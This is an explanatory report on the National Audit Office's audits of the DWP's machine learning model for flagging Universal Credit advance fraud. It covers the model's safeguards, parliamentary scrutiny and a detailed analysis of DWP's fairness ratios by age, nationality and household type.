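# The National Audit Office's scrutiny of machine learning for benefit fraud at the UK Department for Work and Pensions

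## The benefit, the fraud model and the auditor

The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to score each request for a Universal Credit advance by its risk of fraud. Universal Credit is the main benefit for working-age households, and an advance is an early payment that the claimant must repay. Requests with high scores go to a member of staff, who approves or declines them before any money is paid. The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits public spending for Parliament and is independent of government, first described the model publicly in July 2022 and has reported on it several times since. Much of what outsiders know about the model comes from those reports and from what MPs and campaigners then got the DWP to disclose.

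### Advances and the fraud they attracted

Universal Credit replaced six older means-tested benefits, and DWP pays it monthly in arrears. New claimants wait at least five weeks for their first payment while the department assesses their income and eligibility, according to the National Audit Office's *Universal Credit advances fraud* (2020). Those who cannot wait may ask for an advance of up to the estimated first payment. The advance is interest-free, and DWP recovers it from later payments, usually over 24 months. In the worked example in the government's guidance, *Universal Credit advances*, a claimant borrows £344, repays £14.33 a month, and so receives a first payment of £329.67. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025), reports that the department made 1.4 million advances to new claimants in 2024-25, worth £0.8 billion. The average advance was therefore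 roughly £570.

DWP pays an advance before it has finished checking the claim, which is the purpose of the scheme but also leaves it open to fraud. By mid-2019 national media were reporting that people had invented circumstances to get larger advances, or had applied using other people's personal details, sometimes without their consent. Tips on how to do this were allegedly circulating on social media.

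Until July 2018 claimants could apply only by phone or in person. DWP then opened online applications, partly to relieve hardship during the five-week wait and partly to save an estimated £21 million a year in staff time. Suspected fraud rose soon afterwards and peaked at over 15,000 cases in July 2019. The minister Guy Opperman (2019) told Parliament in a written answer, *Universal Credit*, that from 18 September 2019 claimants had to attend a jobcentre interview to verify their identity first. By December the monthly count had dropped to just over 2,000. DWP told the National Audit Office that it had known about the fraud risk when it moved applications online, but it could produce no evidence that it had considered the risk in making that decision.

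By the end of 2019 DWP had identified 97,780 suspected cases. The NAO put their value at between £98 million and £147 million. DWP had multiplied the number of cases by an average advance of £1,000 for the low figure and £1,500 for the high one. The redacted *DWP Data Protection Impact Assessment* quotes the calculation. Investigators had taken an initial look at about a third of the cases, enough for DWP to suspect nearly all of them, but it had penalised only a little over 4,000 people, and courts had passed sentence in six cases. The auditors thought there might be nearly 50,000 more suspicious cases, worth up to £74 million, that DWP had not yet found.

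During the pandemic, DWP dropped the face-to-face appointment for an advance, one of around 200 controls it relaxed so that it could pay millions of new claimants on time. According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2022), the appointment had still not been restored in April 2022, and this was one of four remaining relaxations that DWP had rated as a high fraud risk when it introduced them.

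In its *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a record published in December 2025 under the government's transparency standard for algorithms, the Department for Work and Pensions says the model replaced compulsory face-to-face appointments. That is a fair description of the six months before the pandemic, but not of the fourteen months before that, when people could get an advance online without an interview and fraud rose sharply. Any comparison of the model's burden on claimants with what went before therefore depends on which of these periods it uses.

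### Why a financial auditor looks at an algorithm

The head of the NAO is the Comptroller and Auditor General (C&AG), currently Gareth Davies, an officer of the House of Commons. His office audits the yearly accounts of every government department. It also carries out value-for-money studies, which assess whether a department has used its resources well. The NAO has discussed the advances model in both kinds of work.

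The yearly audit includes an opinion on regularity. Davies must obtain reasonable assurance that a department spent its money for the purposes Parliament intended and in line with the governing legislation. Legislation sets who may receive each benefit and how much, so a payment to someone with no entitlement, or at the wrong rate, is irregular, whether through fraud or mistake. Underpayments caused by official error are also irregular.

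In the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), Davies qualified the regularity opinion on DWP for the 38th year running, meaning that he gave it with a stated exception. The exception covers benefit spending other than State Pension. The department overpaid an estimated 6.0% of that spending, or £9.7 billion, in 2025-26. Davies left State Pension out of the exception because its errors, about £620 million out of £145.8 billion, were too small to be material.

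The advances model has almost no bearing on the auditor's qualified opinion, which would remain qualified even if the model were perfect. DWP estimates that fraud and error in advances came to between £0 and £60 million in 2024-25, a year in which it overpaid £9.5 billion across all benefits.

Alongside his opinion, the C&AG publishes a narrative Report on Accounts, which explains where the irregular spending arises and what the department is doing about it. The Public Accounts Committee (PAC), the House of Commons committee that questions departments on the NAO's findings, had recommended that DWP make progress against advances fraud. Part of DWP's response was to try out a risk model, so the auditors described the model in their July 2022 report. The National Audit Office warned that it could "inadvertently obstruct fair access to benefits" if it picked out people with a protected characteristic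 (one of the nine attributes, such as age, disability and race, on which the Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination) more often than others. Because the auditor checks whether the department pays what the law prescribes, he has reason to care about fair access as well as the money lost.

The Public Law Project, a legal charity that had been trying to find out about DWP's automated systems, believed those few paragraphs were the first confirmation that the department was using machine learning to detect Universal Credit fraud. Its legal director, Ariane Adam, complained that DWP had refused many freedom of information requests on the subject, and argued that without transparency nobody could tell whether such a system worked "reliably, lawfully or fairly".

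PAC makes the department answer for findings of this kind. It questions senior officials, usually with the C&AG present, then publishes recommendations to which the government must reply. The Public Accounts Committee's inquiry page, *Department for Work and Pensions Accounts 2021-22* (2022), lists a report in November 2022 and a government reply the following February. In response to the report, DWP committed to telling Parliament every year how its data analytics affect protected groups and vulnerable claimants. The NAO could then check on this commitment in its next report, and PAC could ask about it at its next hearing, as it did in September 2023 with Davies present.

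### From old claims to a decision

The clearest public account of how the model works is a flow chart in the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2023). When an MP asked Peter Schofield, DWP's most senior civil servant, what machine learning was, he recommended the chart. DWP's 2025 publications add some of the missing detail.

The model is a supervised binary classifier, which learns from past examples that people have already sorted into two classes and then sorts new cases the same way. DWP trained it on older claims that a fraud investigator had judged to be advances fraud or not. The algorithm looks for patterns in the characteristics of those claims that tend to go with a finding of fraud. The fraud labels in the training data therefore reflect investigators' conclusions, including any mistakes or prejudices, and leave out fraud that nobody noticed.

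DWP keeps secret most of the characteristics that the model uses. In 2023 the auditors wrote only that the data might include some protected characteristics. The National Audit Office's 2025 value-for-money study, *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error*, states that age is the only protected characteristic the model uses, because age can affect the size of an advance.

When someone requests an advance, the Universal Credit system passes the claim's data to the model in real time, and the model returns a probability that the advance is fraudulent. If the probability exceeds a set threshold, the request becomes a referral and DWP holds the payment until a member of staff has responded. A lower threshold would catch more fraud but also hold up more honest claimants' payments, and more training would not remove this trade-off.

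The member of staff reviews the available information and approves or declines the request. A referred claimant may have to find extra evidence, and DWP puts the median delay at one day for requests that staff go on to approve. If DWP declines the request, the claimant can make another, and the underlying Universal Credit claim does not automatically fail. The claimant can also ask DWP to look at the decision again, ideally with new evidence, as Citizens Advice's *Get a Universal Credit advance payment* recommends.

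DWP calls this human decision the "ultimate safeguard" and states that the model makes no automated decisions. The department writes in its transparency record that a human makes all payment decisions, but it also measures the one-day delay against requests "that are approved automatically". Both statements can be true only if the first refers to requests that the model has referred. So a computer can approve an advance, but only a person can refuse one after the model refers it, which is the right arrangement for a claimant worried about losing money to a machine's error.

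Finally, the outcomes of these reviews go back into the model's training data. DWP retrains the model if its performance drops significantly or if a fairness assessment finds disparities between groups. This kind of feedback has a well-known weakness. Staff mostly review requests that the model has already flagged as risky, so a model trained only on those reviews would learn little about the fraud it had missed, and retraining could steadily reinforce the patterns it already flags.

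One safeguard that helps with this is the control group that DWP mixes into the referrals, so that staff also receive requests that the model did not score as high risk. DWP does not show staff a risk score or tell them that the model produced a referral, or why. When the National Audit Office first described the random cases, it said they were meant to discourage staff from assuming that every referral is fraudulent and to let the department monitor the accuracy of staff decisions. The control group is also the benchmark for DWP's claim that the model is around three times more effective than random selection at finding fraud risk.

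The blinding works less well if only a few referrals are controls, because experienced staff could then reasonably assume that any request they see is suspicious. Hiding the model's reasons also makes it harder for reviewers to spot when a case was referred for a bad reason. DWP has chosen to protect reviewers' independence rather than keep that check. The choice seems defensible, though it leaves the department's analysts to catch systematic errors.

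By July 2025, DWP had deployed only the advances model at scale. Four others were in development or testing, three of them aimed at undeclared self-employed earnings, undeclared savings and other assets, and undeclared partners. These three would deal with far larger sums than the advances model.

### When it started, and whether payments still stop

The auditors have given two starting dates for the model. In 2023 they wrote that DWP had used it "since 2021-22", and in 2025 "since May 2022". According to the first disclosure, the department ran the model during 2021-22 to find fraud in advances already in payment, and expected to try it on requests before payment "early in 2022-23", a financial year that began in April 2022. May 2022 fits that plan, so the later date is almost certainly the start of the pre-payment check that DWP operates today.

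A second discrepancy concerns the hold on payments. The BBC's *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*, a news story from January 2024, could leave readers thinking that DWP had dropped it. The story is based on evidence that Neil Couling, the senior official in charge of Universal Credit, gave on 10 January to the Work and Pensions Committee, a separate group of MPs that scrutinises the department. In the transcript published by UK Parliament, an MP asks, in a question about machine learning, what happens to a person's benefit while staff check a claim. Couling replied that "we used to suspend all the cases, and now we don't suspend", provided the claimant responds.

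Couling was talking about regular payments on Universal Credit claims sent for an enhanced check, and nobody in that exchange mentioned advances. Suspensions of that kind had caused real trouble. *Risky business*, Stevens's article for the Child Poverty Action Group, described claimants who went without their benefit for months after DWP had flagged them as a high fraud risk, including 29 in one MP's constituency.

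The assurance had limits even for those claims. Two weeks after the hearing, the minister Paul Maynard (2024) confirmed in a written answer, *Social Security Benefits*, that payments would continue for people who supplied all the evidence on time. He added that DWP's Enhanced Review Team might suspend payments where evidence was late or the risk of fraud or error was high. The hold on advances remained in October 2025, when the National Audit Office described payment of a referred advance as paused until a caseworker had responded.

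## What the auditor checked and what it reported

The NAO first described the advances model briefly in 2022. It has since examined the model in detail twice, in the July 2023 report on DWP's accounts and in the value-for-money study of October 2025. Gareth Davies gave the model one paragraph in his 2024 report on the accounts and did not mention machine learning in the 2025 and 2026 reports.

### The 2023 report

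The National Audit Office reported in July 2023 that DWP was investing about £70 million in advanced analytics between 2022-23 and 2024-25, and expected this to help save around £1.6 billion by 2030-31. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* misprints the savings figure as £6.1 billion. Fraud in advances was far too small to yield £1.6 billion, so most of the savings had to come from other tools. DWP could not yet separate what analytics saved from what its counter-fraud teams saved in other ways.

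Davies wrote that using machine learning to prioritise reviews carries an "inherent risk" of bias against vulnerable people or protected groups, which could come from the data or the design of the model. He accepted that DWP had to hide its methods from fraudsters, but thought it should still be able to show that it was not treating any group unfairly.

Before launch, DWP had tested its analytics tools for disproportionate effects on three of the nine protected characteristics: age, gender and pregnancy. The results were largely inconclusive because the training data covered few claimants compared with the whole population and, for some characteristics, included too few relevant cases to reveal a disparity. Such results don't show that a model is unbiased, because the tests could easily have missed a real bias.

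The tests produced some evidence that some of the models were biased towards selecting older claimants. DWP replied that it expected this, at least for people over 25. Universal Credit pays them more, so fraudsters tend to claim to be over 25, and a model trained on past fraud will learn that pattern. This is a sensible explanation for a jump in selections at age 25, but it does not explain why the model would refer too many claimants aged 45 and over, as DWP found two years later.

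DWP also told the auditors that it repeated the analysis every week and had found no further statistically significant disparities. This offers limited reassurance, because one week's referrals make a small sample in which only a large disparity would reach significance. Davies did not report whether DWP pooled data from several weeks.

DWP had no usable data for most protected characteristics. Claimants do not always answer the optional questions about themselves, and DWP kept some personal data separate from its fraud analytics platform for security reasons. It planned to move that data to the platform "soon". Davies nevertheless concluded that DWP had "tight governance and control" over machine learning. He recommended that DWP regularly publish summaries of its bias assessments and of any effect on customer service, such as delays to first payments.

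### The reports from 2024 to 2026

In July 2024 the National Audit Office relayed DWP's statement that a completed fairness analysis gave no cause for concern when considered alongside the department's safeguards. DWP said it was withholding the results so that fraudsters could not work out how the model operated. The auditor also relayed DWP's statement that legitimate claimants whose requests the model referred waited little longer than others, because agents dealt with referred cases first. So DWP had acted on the part of the 2023 recommendation about customer service but not the part about bias. Davies did not remark on this. He made no new recommendations that year, on the grounds that DWP was still carrying out one fraud plan and developing the next.

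The National Audit Office did not cover machine learning in its July 2025 report on accounts, but it did announce the study of overpayments that it published that October. By then DWP had released its first detailed fairness figures. The auditors concluded from these figures, more bluntly than DWP had, that the model was over-referring claimants aged 45 and over and people who were not UK nationals. They also explained that this matters even when staff go on to approve the request, because the work of finding extra evidence falls disproportionately on the groups that the model refers too often.

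The National Audit Office also found that DWP could now test only one protected characteristic, age. The pre-launch tests had covered three, though they were inconclusive. DWP analyses a characteristic only if it has data for at least 70% of the people concerned, and too few of the claimants the model referred had answered the optional equality questions. In 2023 the department had said it was working towards testing a wider range of characteristics.

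DWP could not tell the auditors what the model cost to build and run, because it could not separate this from its wider spending on analytics. A value-for-money study therefore could not compare the estimated saving of £4.4 million over three years with the model's cost.

None of the study's six recommendations concerns fairness testing or over-referral. The closest is that DWP should build on its use of data analytics and explore emerging technologies, taking account of cost-effectiveness. The National Audit Office's conclusion does add that DWP must manage the potential for adverse impacts on claimants. The omission is reasonably defensible, because the study was about whether DWP was reducing overpayments, and DWP had already said that it would improve the model and repeat the analysis. But the auditors thought the over-referral important enough to include in their summary, and they set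 no deadline for fixing it. Civil Service World's *Digital and data challenges could hamper DWP's fraud strategy, NAO warns* described the study as positive apart from its concerns about data.

The July 2026 report on accounts again does not mention machine learning, but one of its proposals could matter for future models. Davies has so far treated fraud and error above 1% of spending as material. The National Audit Office is now considering a higher threshold, based on what a cost-effective set of controls could achieve, and is using Universal Credit as the test case. Its staff and DWP officials are holding workshops on the main causes of loss and the controls that address them. If DWP uses models to reduce those losses, the auditors will have a financial reason to test how well the models work, which the sums at stake in advances never gave them.

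The National Audit Office published *DWP's approach to innovation* three months later, on 21 October 2026. The auditors looked at the department's culture, its appetite for risk and six case examples. They found valuable experiments, including the use of AI to keep child maintenance payments going and to write staff training materials. They credited DWP with piloting innovations before scaling them up, and concluded that it should apply good practice more consistently.

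### How strong the audit evidence is

Almost everything the NAO has reported about the model comes from DWP's documents, officials or published figures.

| What the auditors reported | Where they got it |
|---|---|
| The steps and safeguards in the 2023 and 2025 flow charts | DWP's governance documents and other documentation |
| Weekly retesting had found no further disparities (2023) | "DWP told us" |
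| The 2024 fairness results gave no cause for concern (2024) | DWP's annual report |
| The model over-refers older claimants and non-UK nationals (2025) | DWP's published fairness assessment |
| The model is about three times as effective as random selection (2025) | DWP's published fairness assessment |
| DWP was still testing and evaluating its other models (2025) | "DWP told us" |

Neither detailed report describes the auditors running the model, recalculating the fairness statistics from case records or re-examining a sample of referrals. For the 2025 study, the National Audit Office lists its evidence on machine learning as the published fairness results, unpublished documents on fairness assessments of this model and others, and interviews with officials. It also interviewed the Child Poverty Action Group, Citizens Advice, the Public Law Project and the welfare rights website rightsnet.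 Outside organisations told it that they could not scrutinise DWP's use of AI effectively without more transparency.

The NAO has checked other DWP work more closely. For the 2024-25 accounts, Davies had to decide whether certain underpayments were the claimant's mistake or the department's, so the NAO tested a sample of cases itself, and he disagreed with DWP's judgement in some of them. For its work on Targeted Case Reviews, in which agents check Universal Credit claims already in payment, the auditors visited a service centre and watched the agents. They describe no similar visit to the staff who review the model's referrals. Such a visit would have been useful, because those staff are supposed to be the main safeguard and their decisions also feed back into the training data.

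The audit evidence supports the claim that DWP has written down sensible safeguards and has a process for measuring disparities. There is little evidence on whether reviewers decide independently, or how often they wrongly decline an honest request. The phrase "tight governance and control" is therefore better supported as a description of how the safeguards are designed than of how they work in practice.

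The NAO's account is more credible because its staff read papers that DWP had not published, and because DWP would have been misleading its own statutory auditor if it had misdescribed its model. The most critical finding, on over-referral, is also based on DWP's own figures, which the department had no motive to make look worse.

### What DWP promised Parliament

DWP promised yearly reporting after PAC's November 2022 report, but did not publish its first detailed fairness figures until July 2025.

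In the summer of 2023 DWP told the NAO that it would send the committee a reporting plan by November. The committee reported again in December 2023 and asked DWP to consider how machine learning affected legitimate claims and whether it was affecting any specific groups. According to the Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee*, the MPs concluded that the department "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", and DWP then committed to publishing its analysis of bias. According to a written answer on Parallel Parliament, DWP had assessed all its fraud-risk unit's machine learning models for bias, had found no areas of concern so far, and would publish the outcomes in its annual report in summer 2024.

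DWP published that annual report on 22 July 2024 without the results, saying only that they raised no "immediate concerns" about discrimination, unfairness or harm to claimants. The Public Law Project, a charity, accused DWP of failing to deliver on its promise in *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*. It also complained of "weak compliance" with the committee's recommendation, as quoted in Think Digital Partners' *DWP criticised for lack of transparency around automation and AI use* (2024). The complaint was fair, because nobody outside DWP could check the assurance without numbers, and the word "immediate" did not rule out later concerns.

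The committee tried again with a hearing on 5 December 2024 and a report on 31 January 2025, and the government formally replied on 6 May, according to UK Parliament's *DWP Customer Service and Accounts 2023-24* (2024). The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs* reports that the MPs remained concerned that a model trained on historical data could take on human biases, and that a system error could harm claimants on a wide scale. They asked for the latest fairness results, "in confidence if necessary".

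DWP shared its 2024 results with committee members at a private briefing in June 2025. The following month it went further than they had asked and published an assessment covering 2024-25, *Fairness assessment including statistical analysis*. On its web page for the document, the department calls the figures "ad-hoc statistics", although it had promised to provide them every year.

Since then the committee's attention seems to have shifted. It took evidence for its next report on 4 December 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25* (2025). In that report, published in February 2026, the MPs pressed DWP to take its own errors as seriously as claimants'. The committee's chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, warned of "overreach" in the department's new powers to get information from banks and recover money directly from people's accounts, according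 to Credit Connect's *DWP faces scrutiny over bank account check powers*. In a follow-up on 21 May, summarised in the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Chair to the Permanent Secretary* (2026), he asked for more assurance on three points, none of them about machine learning: whether DWP's 2.8% target for overpayments was really the lowest achievable rate, what it was doing about official error, and its plans for sharing data with the Department for Education.

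Individual MPs have kept asking about the models. In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer requested, for each year since 2023, the number of claims that AI or machine learning models had referred for investigation, with referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic. Replying for DWP on 22 October, Lilian Greenwood gave no rates and wrote that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This is literally true, because the advances model sends requests to a caseworker, not a fraud investigator. But a reader unfamiliar with the model could easily conclude that DWP had no such system, and Greenwood did not mention the figures DWP had published fifteen months earlier.

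### Models beyond advances

DWP piloted models for undeclared partners, self-employed earnings, savings and housing in 2022-23. As of October 2025 it was still developing the first three, but the auditors no longer listed the housing model and did not explain why. Their list instead included a model to help DWP detect and correct fraud and error in Universal Credit claims. The department expected to decide during 2025-26 which of the listed models to put into live service.

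Some of this slowness was deliberate. Tech Monitor's *DWP fraud and error AI is still in its infancy* reports that Neil Couling told MPs, after the 2023 audit report, that he was resisting pressure to "go faster and snatch at success". Poor data is also an obstacle. DWP pointed the auditors to Denmark, which it said has around 100 machine learning models for tackling fraud. The Danish government had first spent three or four years making its data accurate and consistent across public services. DWP's systems still let staff enter an address in several formats, which makes it harder to match records for the same person.

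A new model could affect the most people through Targeted Case Reviews. DWP completed about 924,000 of these reviews in 2024-25. Claimants have two weeks to send evidence, and DWP may suspend their payments if it is late. They then have a telephone interview, which in 2023 usually took around 90 minutes. DWP hopes the reviews will save £13.6 billion by March 2030, and had achieved 4% of that by March 2025.

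Until recently, DWP used simple business rules to choose claims for review, and chose some others at random. In 2024-25 agents found an error in 20% of the claims they reviewed, while DWP had expected 24%. Statisticians also found errors in 24% of a random sample taken for the national fraud statistics, so the targeting looks worse than choosing claims at random. DWP objects that the statisticians count any error above 10p, while its agents look for bigger ones. In an equality analysis of October 2024, DWP put the gain from targeting at around 12 percentage points. That gain could be consistent with the 20% and 24% figures if agents find far fewer errors in randomly chosen claims than the statisticians do, but the NAO published no separate figure for those reviews.

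At a 20% success rate, roughly 740,000 reviews that year found nothing wrong. The best argument for using machine learning here is that more accurate selection could spare many of those claimants a review. But a model could also concentrate reviews on particular groups. An equality analysis by DWP had already found that people with certain protected characteristics were overrepresented among the claimants DWP reviewed. The department attributed this to higher error rates in those groups and judged the approach justified.

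By November 2026 DWP was testing a model on real claims to help select Universal Credit cases for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), published on 19 November, reports the department's assurance that AI will only help select cases and that staff will make all decisions. It also reports researchers' warnings that the model could disadvantage some claimants. The model fits the description of the fourth one on the auditors' 2025 list and may well be the same one. Being wrongly selected would be much worse for an honest claimant than the one-day delay the advances model typically causes. But DWP could already compare the people it reviews with all Universal Credit claimants on several protected characteristics, so it should be able to test this model for bias on more than age.

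## How to judge the department's fairness figures

On 17 July 2025 DWP published the only fairness figures that outsiders can use to check its conclusions about the advances model. They cover requests the model scored between April 2024 and March 2025. DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination or harm to legitimate claimants and that it was reasonable to keep using the model, which it planned to retrain. The figures for older claimants look worse than that conclusion suggests, and those for foreign nationals are hard to interpret.

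### The two ratios

The Department for Work and Pensions compares groups on two measures. Each is a relative likelihood, which is one group's rate divided by a comparator group's, so 1 means the rates are equal.

Risking disparity = (share of the group's scored requests that the model rates high risk) ÷ (the same share for the comparator group)

Outcome disparity = (share of the group's referrals that staff decline) ÷ (the same share for the comparator group)

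If a claimant made several requests in the year, DWP picked one at random, so that nobody counted twice.

DWP compares each group with the one that has the most scored requests, because a large group gives steadier ratios. It warns that this comparator is not an ideal for other groups to match. The choice of comparator can also change which ratios count as "notable". Compared with people aged 35 to 44, those aged 45 to 54 have a referral ratio of 1.35, which DWP calls notable, and a correct-referral ratio of 0.86, which it does not. If the comparator were people aged 25 to 34, the same data would give 1.19 and 0.70, and only the correct-referral ratio would be notable.

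DWP applies two tests to each ratio. The first is whether a 95% confidence interval around the ratio excludes 1. If it does, DWP calls the difference statistically significant, which it explains as meaning that the difference is real and not solely due to chance. That is a little too strong, since about one comparison in twenty would pass this test even if the groups were identical. The test is also very easy to pass with a lot of data, and Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* puts the number of requests scored at almost a million a year.

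DWP therefore also looks at size, using the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio as notable if it is below 0.80 or above 1.25 (1 ÷ 0.80). DWP uses the same rule for its benefit sanctions statistics. The cut-offs are a convention, and a ratio of 1.24 is hardly better for claimants than one of 1.26. DWP does not print the confidence intervals, so readers can see which ratios passed the first test but not how precise they are.

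| Group | Comparator | Referral ratio | Correct-referral ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66+ (0.1% of cases) | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
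| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Every ratio here differs significantly from 1 except the 0.97 for non-UK nationals.

The most startling figure, 49.24, is the least important for judging the model. It is the referral rate for people aged 66 and over divided by the rate for people aged 35 to 44. People aged 66 and over can get Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances, such as through a younger partner or a move from tax credits, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) advises caution because there are so few of them. But the figure can be used to estimate the scale of referrals, which DWP withheld from its transparency record. The model cannot have referred more than 100% of requests from people aged 66 and over, so it referred at most one in 49, or about 2%, of those from people aged 35 to 44. By the same arithmetic, it referred fewer than 6% of requests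 from people aged 55 to 65, a group it over-refers.

### Who gets held up and then paid

The referral ratio counts both fraudulent requests, which DWP wanted to stop, and honest ones, which it did not want to delay. Honest claimants will care more about how often the model refers a request that staff later approve. DWP does not publish a comparison on that measure, but readers could calculate it from the two ratios if they had one missing number.

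Suppose the model refers a share *q* of the comparator group's requests, and staff decline a share *p* of those referrals. The share of requests that the model refers and staff then approve is *q*(1 − *p*). For another group with referral ratio *r* and correct-referral ratio *c*, the model refers *rq* of requests and staff decline *cp* of the referrals, which gives *rq*(1 − *cp*). Dividing the second result by the first removes *q*:

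relative rate of referral followed by approval = *r*(1 − *cp*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

DWP does not publish *p*. If it were 0.3, staff would decline three in ten of the comparator's referrals. For people aged 55 to 65, *cp* would be 0.58 × 0.3, or 0.174, and the result would be 2.80 × 0.826 ÷ 0.7, or about 3.3. That is how many times as likely they would be as people aged 35 to 44 to have a request held up and then approved. The figure for non-UK nationals would be 2.3. For people aged 16 to 24 it would be 1.5, lower than their referral ratio, because staff decline a larger share of their referrals than of the comparator's.

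The finding about older claimants does not depend on the illustrative value of 0.3. Whenever *c* is below 1, the result is at least *r*, whatever *p* is. People aged 55 to 65 are therefore at least 2.8 times as likely as the comparator group to be held up and then paid.

The missing number matters more for couples. The model refers them less often than single claimants, but so few of those referrals end in a refusal that, if *p* is 0.3, couples are 1.1 times as likely as single claimants to be delayed and then paid. They are more likely to be delayed and then paid whenever *p* is above about 0.21. Honest claimants in a group can therefore bear a slightly higher burden even when the group's referral ratio is low.

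Multiplying *r* by *c* gives the relative rate at which the model refers a request and staff then decline it, with no need to guess *p*. This rate is about 2.2 for non-UK nationals, 2.0 for people aged 16 to 24 and 1.6 for those aged 55 to 65. It is 0.2 for couples and for people who reported an illness.

None of these ratios shows how many people are affected. Schofield wrote to the PAC that staff had rejected around 7,000 high-risk requests identified by the model in three years (*DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, 2025), or roughly 2,300 a year. If staff decline 30% of all referrals, they approve about 5,400 a year. If they decline only 10%, they approve about 21,000. DWP could publish the percentage that staff decline without disclosing any of the characteristics the model uses, and readers would learn more about the burden on claimants from it than from any other single number.

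### When two ratios agree

DWP does not expect both ratios to equal 1. It notes that fraud is not spread evenly across types of claim, and that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances, so a fraudulent request may resemble honest requests from a group that is no more likely to commit fraud. DWP therefore calls an outcome "good" when the two ratios move in the same direction. If the model refers a group more often and staff also decline more of that group's referrals, DWP infers that the higher referral rate reflects fraud. If the ratios move in different directions, DWP investigates.

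On this test, DWP is satisfied with the results for people under 35, couples and people who reported an illness. It is dissatisfied with the results for people aged 45 and over and for non-UK nationals, so it promised to retrain the model.

However, it is odd to call the result for couples good. If staff decline 30 in every 100 referrals of single claimants, a ratio of 0.24 means that they decline only about 7 in every 100 referrals of couples and pay the other 93. The model refers couples 17% less often than single claimants, but those referrals are right 76% less often. People who reported an illness pass DWP's test in the same way, with referrals that are right about half as often as other people's. In its summary, DWP wrongly attributes a "higher referral rate" and more correct referrals to both groups, when its tables show that both figures are lower.

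The figures for non-UK nationals also fail the test, although staff decline almost the same share of referrals for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals. On accuracy alone, that is the most even result in the table. DWP describes the share as "equivalent" in one place and "reduced" in another.

A better starting point is whether the correct-referral ratio is close to 1, whatever the referral ratio. If a given score means the same chance of fraud for everyone, referrals from different groups should usually be correct about equally often. By that standard, the model does badly for couples, people who reported an illness and people over 55.

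One good reply to this criticism, and to the calculation of who gets held up, is that fraud rates may differ between groups, which makes some measures of fairness impossible to satisfy together. For example, two groups might each make 10,000 requests, with 100 frauds in one and 200 in the other. If a model catches half the fraud in each group, and half of its referrals in each are correct, it refers 50 honest requests from the first group and 100 from the second. Honest people in the second group are then about twice as likely to be held up, even though both accuracy rates are the same for the two groups. To even out the burden, DWP would have to miss more fraud in the second group or make more mistakes in the first. The figures for non-UK nationals could have arisen this way.

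Unequal accuracy does not prove that the model applies a biased threshold. Suppose DWP reviews every request with at least a 5% chance of fraud. If most of the couples it reviews are just above 5%, while the single claimants include some near-certain frauds, staff will decline a much smaller share of the couples even though the threshold is the same for everyone. To test for a biased threshold, DWP would need to compare requests with similar scores and see whether staff decline the same share from each group. It has not published this comparison.

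DWP has not shown that fraud rates differ between these groups. Schofield told the committee that the department has no formal programme of random checks to measure what proportion of advance requests are fraudulent. The control group, a random sample of low-risk requests that staff also review, is a partial substitute. If that sample is large enough, DWP could break the results down by age and nationality.

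All the accuracy figures also depend on what the Department for Work and Pensions counts as a correct referral. In the main text, it describes correct referrals as requests that staff confirmed to be fraudulent, but in the statistical annex it counts every referral for which staff denied payment. Staff might deny an honest request because, for example, the claimant could not produce a document. If this happens more often to people who have recently moved to the UK, the ratio of 0.97 makes the model look fairer to them than it is. If staff are more inclined to believe older people, the model could look less fair to them than it is.

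The evidence against the model is strongest for people aged 55 to 65. The model refers them far more often, staff decline a smaller share of those referrals, and the extra burden on the people staff approve does not depend on the missing number. More fraud among their requests might justify some extra referrals, but it would not explain why so many more of the referrals are wrong. The NAO's conclusion that the model refers non-UK nationals too often is reasonable if the standard is an equal burden on honest claimants, but less clear if the standard is equal accuracy.

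### What DWP could not test

Age was the only protected characteristic that DWP could test under its 70% rule, because it can calculate age from the date of birth on the claim instead of relying on the optional equality questions. DWP counts "prefer not to say" as no answer to those questions.

The rule is sound because people who skip the questions may differ from those who answer, and a ratio based only on those who answer could be badly wrong in either direction. But it also means that the department can run a model indefinitely without learning whether the model treats women, disabled people or ethnic minorities differently. Amnesty International made this point in evidence to the PAC, arguing that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination" while treating that limitation as an excuse (quoted in Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*).

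"Untestable" is too strong a word, because DWP did include gender and pregnancy in its pre-launch tests, though the results were inconclusive. It could also survey a sample of the people the model refers, and publish results for those who did answer, with a clear warning. A flawed estimate would still be more useful than none if it revealed a very large disparity.

DWP says it could not study how characteristics combine because it had only one protected characteristic. That is true of protected characteristics as DWP defines them, but it had age, nationality, household type and reported illness for the same requests. It could have checked, for instance, whether the high referral rate for older people is concentrated among those who are not UK nationals.

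### Nationality and the Equality Act

DWP accepts that the *Equality Act 2010* mentions nationality but maintains that the Act does not protect it. This is misleading, because section 9 defines the protected characteristic of race to include colour, nationality, and ethnic or national origins. According to the Act's official notes, people who share a nationality can be described as a racial group, and one racial group can be made up of several others.

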